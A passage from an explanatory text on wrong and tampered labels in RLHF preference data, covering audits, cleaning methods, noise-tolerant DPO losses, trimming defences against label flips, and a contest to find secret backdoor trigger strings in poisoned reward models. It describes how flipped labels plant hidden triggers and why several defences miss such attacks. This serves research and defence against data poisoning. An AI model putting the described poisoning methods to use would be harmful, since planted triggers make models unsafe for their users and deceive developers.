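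Song and colleagues explain this mainly by differences in strictness, but that doesn't seem to be enough. The three arbitrators found an error in 38%, 35% and 25% of the pairs. If they differed only in strictness, a stricter arbitrator would reject every pair that a more lenient one rejects, and any two would agree on 87% to 97% of pairs. If they rejected pairs independently at those rates, they would agree on 53% to 57%, which is closer to the observed agreement. (The comparison assumes that agreement means the same answer on whether a pair contains an error.) Gemini repeated its own verdict on 91% of the training pairs it judged twice, so each arbitrator may be fairly consistent by its own standard.

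Other language models mostly agreed with the arbitrators. Three models disagreed with about 37% of the labels in the whole test split, but with 73% to 83% of the labels Gemini had rejected. But they also disagreed with 53% to 61% of the flagged labels Gemini had cleared. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the models and arbitrators may share leanings.

The audit could miss a deliberate attack. One flipped label among 15 honest neighbours should stand out, but if someone has flipped most of the labels on a topic, the honest ones will look odd instead. Song and colleagues looked for existing errors and didn't plant any. Checking individual labels also can't find manipulation by selection.

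### How many labels are wrong?

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) describe CHH-RLHF, a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, in *Elephant in the Room*. They had GPT-4 choose the better response in each pair four times and kept only pairs where at least three of the four choices agreed. They also removed pairs with a toxic chosen response, an empty response or two identical responses.

| GPT-4's verdict | Training set | Harmlessness test set |
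|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the human label | 51,714 | 799 |
| Opposes the human label | 20,938 | 485 |
| Toxic, removed | 634 | 903 |
| Split, removed | 2,368 | 116 |
| Identical or empty, removed | 602 | 4 |

In the harmlessness test set, 39% of the pairs were removed as toxic, close to the 44% of chosen responses that Chehbouni and colleagues judged harmful. Less than 1% of the pairs in the training set were removed as toxic, so that set presumably contained few harmlessness comparisons.

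GPT-4's choices differed from more than a quarter of the training labels, but many of those labels may not be mistakes. Its instructions were to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas red-team workers had picked the more harmful response. GPT-4's choice could therefore differ from a label that favours a flat refusal even when the label correctly marks the refusal as less harmful.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an even higher estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, which looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. But their count for HH-RLHF is 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they apparently treated "chosen" and "rejected" as labels on single responses. A chosen response can be worse than a rejected response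 to another prompt, and a tool designed for absolute labels will flag this as an error. For PKU-SafeRLHF they had severity grades, which do describe single responses.

| Check | HH-RLHF training labels rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini, on randomly chosen comparisons | 15% |
| GPT-4's choice of the better response | 27% |
| Cleanlab, on single responses | 39% |

### Does cleaning produce better models?

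Liu and colleagues used DPO to train each of two models once on the original data and once on the cleaned data. The reward model Starling-34B scored the harmlessness of both models about 0.8 points higher after training on the cleaned data. The cleaned set apparently uses GPT-4's choices as labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing pairs or relabelling them raised the scores.

The gains from the 2026 audit were smaller. Gemini confirmed 3,873 errors in the training split, or 2.4% of it. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on several versions of the data. The model trained on the uncleaned version ranked 68.5% of test pairs correctly. Flipping the reversed labels and removing pairs where both labels were wrong raised this to 69.0%. On the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini would reverse, the best version gained 3.5 points, or five pairs. Further runs with different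 random seeds supported the gain on those pairs, but the average improvement on the whole corrected test set was only 0.15 points.

This fits the earlier finding that scattered errors do little damage. Even without cleaning the data, the trained model's predictions matched only 41% of the labels confirmed as wrong, compared with 71% of ordinary labels.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods by training Llama 3 8B on the results. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' responses, and higher is better:

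| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 6.32 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 6.93 |
| Flip labels that GPT-4o rejects | 5.77 | 5.75 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 8.48 |
| Flip labels that most of the six reject | 7.01 | 3.18 |
| Remove labels that all six reject | 6.28 | 3.27 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 7.03 |

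Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than flipping them. Yeh and Li point out that flipping a label helps only if the original was backwards and can't repair a pair in which both responses are harmful. Using several reward models also helped, because they tended to disagree on such pairs, whereas a single judge had to choose one response and often kept the pair by chance.

Removing the PKU-SafeRLHF labels that all six reward models contradicted roughly halved the score, yet removing those and many more gave the best score. This is hard to explain, though chance differences between training runs may be part of the reason. Keeping only complex prompts, a method that doesn't use the labels, also scored higher than no cleaning on both datasets, so not every gain here comes from fixing labels.

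Cleaning can also do harm. On PKU-SafeRLHF, seven of the 13 methods scored lower than no cleaning at all. Yeh and Li note that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so the benchmark can't measure how many errors a method misses or how many good labels it throws away.

### Training that expects errors

Instead of cleaning the data, a developer can change the loss so that bad labels have less effect. *Label smoothing* assumes that each label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. With $g$ as the DPO score gap between the chosen and rejected response, the loss becomes

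$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)$$

This is the loss for Constitutional AI's uncertain labels with $p = 1-\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

A variant called rDPO instead tries to undo the shrinkage that flips cause:

$$L = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

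A training loss that corrects for an assumed rate of flipped labels pushes the model harder on every label. If the assumed rate is right, the extra push from the wrong labels cancels part of the extra push from the correct ones, and the average equals the push that clean labels would give.

Both methods treat a clear-cut pair and a confusing one as equally likely to have a flipped label. FA-DPO, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose, estimates a separate chance $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair and uses the loss

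$$L = -\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(g) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-g)\big)$$

With a flip chance of 0.2, a label pushes the score gap this hard:

| Probability the model gives the label | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |

The last row matters most for labelling mistakes. When a partly trained model assigns a label a very low probability, plain DPO updates the model strongly to fit that label, and label smoothing does so almost as strongly. FA-DPO gives the label little weight. If the estimated probability that the label was flipped exceeds 0.5, FA-DPO trains the model towards the opposite label.

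FA-DPO estimates the chance that a label was flipped from the lengths of the responses, how predictable they are to the model and the size of the score gap. Xu and colleagues tested it with up to 40% of the labels flipped. With 40% flipped on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly with FA-DPO, 65.7% with label smoothing and 65.0% with plain DPO. The gap was much larger on HH Golden, where a 1-billion-parameter model reached 98.8% with FA-DPO and 58.6% with plain DPO. HH Golden is unusually easy, since plain DPO reached 98.9% on it without added flips.

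The tests favoured FA-DPO because the researchers chose which labels to flip using the same kind of model that FA-DPO fits, and FA-DPO used response length. Someone who flips every label on prompts containing a secret word leaves no trace in response length. Xu and colleagues also assume that all the labels reflect a single human intention and that flips come from outside influences such as distraction or tampering.

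SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, trains a reward model while leaving out the labels that fit worst with its predictions for similar text. The developer sets the share of labels to keep, ideally 100% minus the error rate, but that rate is normally unknown. In one test, the reward model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with simulated label errors. Using its scores as the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 0.727 to 0.745. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if an attacker's labels form a pattern as regular as that of honest labels.

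### A guarantee against a limited number of flips

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed DPO methods that don't try to identify wrong labels. The methods rely on the fact that, in a log-linear policy, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. The vector's length is the same whichever response is labeled "chosen", so a developer can calculate that length before training, even from corrupted data.

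*Trim-K* removes the $K$ pairs with the longest vectors, because flipping their labels could do the most damage. *Soft-Trim-K* keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. In the main experiment, the pair with the longest vector kept about 9% of its normal weight.

The guarantee says that if an attacker flips at most $K$ labels, the gradient stays within a known distance of the one that plain DPO would get from clean data. Write $s_1, s_2, \dots$ for the lengths in descending order and $N$ for the number of pairs. For Trim-K, the explicit limit is

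$$\frac{K s_{K+1} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j}{N} + \frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

The first part is the damage from discarding good data, and the second is the damage that flipped labels among the remaining pairs can still do.

This explicit limit for Trim-K is always looser than the limit for plain DPO. Without any defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j / N$, which is already one of the terms above. With 42,000 pairs, 420 flips and every length equal to 1, the limit is 0.030 with trimming and 0.010 without. Trimming may still do better in practice, because removing pairs often changes the average gradient less than the formula allows. Yang and colleagues say that their stability result doesn't rank the methods.

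The case for trimming therefore rests on experiments. The main one used 160,000 preferences from Reddit, flipped 30% of them and measured how far the trained policy ended up from one trained on clean data:

| Attack | Method | Distance from the clean policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the pairs with the longest vectors | Plain DPO | 0.155 |
| | Soft-Trim-K | 0.064 |
| | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Aims for a chosen policy | DPO with a pull towards the starting model | 0.130 |
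| | Soft-Trim-K with the same pull | 0.123 |
| | Trim-K with the same pull | 0.118 |

The first attack is the best case for Trim-K, which removes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped. Trimming reduced the distance by only 9% against the second attack.

Yang and colleagues also tested attacks of different sizes on three datasets, including HH-RLHF. The versions with the extra pull did better than plain DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were flipped, but with fewer flips, the defence could lower performance more than the attack did. The marker attacks described earlier needed between 0.5% and 5% of labels to be flipped.

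The developer also has to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method discards more good data than necessary. The proofs cover only log-linear policies, and the other models tested were small.

### Testing the trained model

Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs says little about a marked attack, as Rando and Tramèr's experiments showed, because those pairs don't contain the marker.

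Held-out pairs can also fail to reveal a corrupted topic if the people who labelled the training data labelled them too. Suppose a dishonest labeller has reversed the comparisons about dogs in both the training and the test data. A reward model that learned the reversed order would score higher on those test pairs than one trained on honest labels. A small set of trustworthy pairs would expose the problem, provided the developer knew which topic to test. A fall in accuracy from 74% to 26% on one topic should be obvious with only 25 pairs.

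A hidden marker is harder to find because it could be almost any string. Rando and colleagues describe a 2024 contest that tested whether people could find such markers. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's harmlessness data, each with a different secret string in 25% of the comparisons. The models behaved safely on ordinary prompts. Contestants received the models, a clean version of the data and a clean reward model, and searched for the strings that made responses most harmful.

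The organisers added up each team's average reward on the five models. The total was 12.0 without any string and −37.7 with the real strings. The top two teams came close, reaching −33.4 and −29.7. The second-placed team found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". But five of the 12 teams achieved less than a quarter of the possible drop.

The two best teams compared the five models with each other. Words and word fragments from a model's secret string appear unusually often in its training data, so that model represents them differently from the other four. A developer would rarely be able to make this comparison, because it requires several copies of a model with different secret strings. The contest was also easier than a real search because the organisers used many corrupted labels and gave hints, including that the strings had no spaces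 and that some were readable English.

A successful search doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the winning team found another string that produced even more harmful responses and shared no word fragments with the real one. The team had probably found an ordinary weakness in the model.

### Mistake, attack or minority view?

Suppose a labeller marks the polite tip about poisoning a dog as less harmful than the rude refusal. The dataset records the same label whether the labeller clicked on the wrong response, wanted to corrupt the model, or sincerely thought that the insult would hurt most users and that almost nobody would act on the tip.

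Now suppose 1,000 people judge this pair. Of these, 850 call the tip more harmful, 100 sincerely disagree, 45 make a mistake and 5 are attackers. The best-fitting score gap depends on whose labels the developer keeps:

| Labels kept | Gap in favour of the refusal |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1.7 |
| All except the mistakes and attacks | 2.1 |
| Only the majority's 850 | No upper limit |

Removing every label that disagrees with the majority gets rid of the 50 bad ones, but two-thirds of the labels removed are sincere. The remaining labels contain no disagreement, so a reward model trained on them can become far too confident.

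Labels like the one about drinking and driving are the strongest argument for filtering. It's hard to think of a value that would make testing your driving while drunk the safer advice, so keeping that label doesn't protect anyone's sincere opinion. A marked attack may also need only a few hundred flipped labels, so even a filter that catches some of them could stop it. To limit the damage to sincere views, the 2026 audit instructed its arbitrators not to reject a label when both responses were poor or the choice was a matter of taste, but the three arbitrators still disagreed often.

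Disagreeing labels can be worth keeping because the minority may know something the majority doesn't. For example, only a few labellers may recognise a coded insult against a small group, and a majority vote would remove their labels. The 2026 audit exempted about 1.5% of prompts from deletion because they had no close neighbours, so disagreement with other labels was weak evidence that their labels were wrong. This exemption protects prompts on rare subjects, but minority labels on common subjects can still be deleted.

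A filter also has biases. If six reward models decide which labels to remove, new data can't easily correct a mistake that most of them share. Anyone who can rewrite an AI arbitrator's instructions can influence which labels are kept, much as a biased rubric can skew the labels an AI labeller gives.

Developers can more easily tell mistakes, sincere views and attacks apart if they record who made each label and ask for a reason. Mistakes should be scattered and often disappear when the labeller sees the pair again. A sincere view should recur in related comparisons and come with an explanation. An attack is likely to concentrate on one topic or marker and come from a few accounts. These signs aren't conclusive, because a patient attacker can give consistent answers and plausible reasons. While someone checks a suspect label, developers can lower its weight instead of deleting it. This keeps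 some of the label's information if it turns out to be sincere, but leaves some of the damage in place if it doesn't.
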